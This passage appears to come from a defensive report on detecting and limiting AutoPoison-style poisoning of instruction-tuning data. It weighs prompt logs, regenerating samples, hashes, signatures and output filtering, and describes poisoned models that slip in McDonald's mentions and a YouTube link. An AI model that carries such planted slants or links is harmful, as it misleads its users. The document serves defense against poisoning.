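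Logging preserves the text that produced each response. That text otherwise disappears from the dataset, a weakness that AutoPoison exploits. If a pipeline stores the complete generation prompt beside each response, a developer who later finds a suspicious name can look up which seeds or documents were in the oracle model's prompt. NSA and its partners recommend keeping such records in a signed, append-only ledger. NIST describes a related technique, poison forensics, which traces a model's misbehavior back to the training examples responsible. With a log, the developer could then trace those examples to the text that caused them and remove everything else that text influenced.

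A prompt log is less useful when it comes with somebody else's dataset, because an AutoPoison attacker would leave the adversarial context out of the log, just as they leave it out of the data. The buyer could check the log by sending some of the recorded prompts to the same oracle, but the oracle's answers vary, and the company that runs the model may have changed or withdrawn it.

A developer can check the dataset without trusting a log by regenerating a sample of it. The developer sends perhaps 1,000 of the dataset's instructions to a trusted oracle, with nothing added, and compares the new answers with the stored ones. At a 1% poison ratio, the stored answers should contain about ten mentions of McDonald's. Even these might stand out, because the new answers would probably contain very few. Localize-and-Detect makes a similar comparison between two models' answers, and its results suggest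 that the comparison would rule out many innocent phrases. Differences could still arise because the two oracles write differently. The check also fails if the slant comes from a source document that the developer leaves in the "clean" prompt.

Signatures and hashes are the best-established controls, but they solve a narrower problem, which is detecting changes to a file and showing who approved it. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. The publisher posts the hash so that anyone who downloads the data can recompute it and compare. NIST recommends this for datasets that consist of web addresses, because an attacker may take over a site after the list is published. A digital signature also shows who approved the file. NSA and its partners want developers to sign fine-tuning data, have each person who changes it sign the new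 version, and abort training if the database fails its certificate check.

None of this shows how a response was written. In AutoPoison, the attacker may be the publisher, and the signature on the poisoned dataset would then be valid. The signature would still tie the data to a name and help other developers find their copies once somebody discovered the problem. The guidance also encourages buyers to demand a formal certificate that a dataset contains no "known" compromised data, but an honest supplier who hadn't noticed the poison could sign one.

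Later findings cast doubt on some of the guidance. It recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples when there are few of them. That may work against AutoPoison, but Clarke and colleagues have since found that clean data can strengthen poison that has a trigger. The guidance also recommends anomaly detection, which has missed fluent, on-topic poison in later tests.

NIST advises developers to treat a model as an untrusted part of a larger system and to limit the damage its output can do. An application could block the YouTube link planted in the 2023 experiments by refusing to display any link that did not come from the user or from a search the application ran itself. This defense would work even if no one knew whether the model was poisoned, but it would not block planted text without a link, such as a recommendation for a hamburger.
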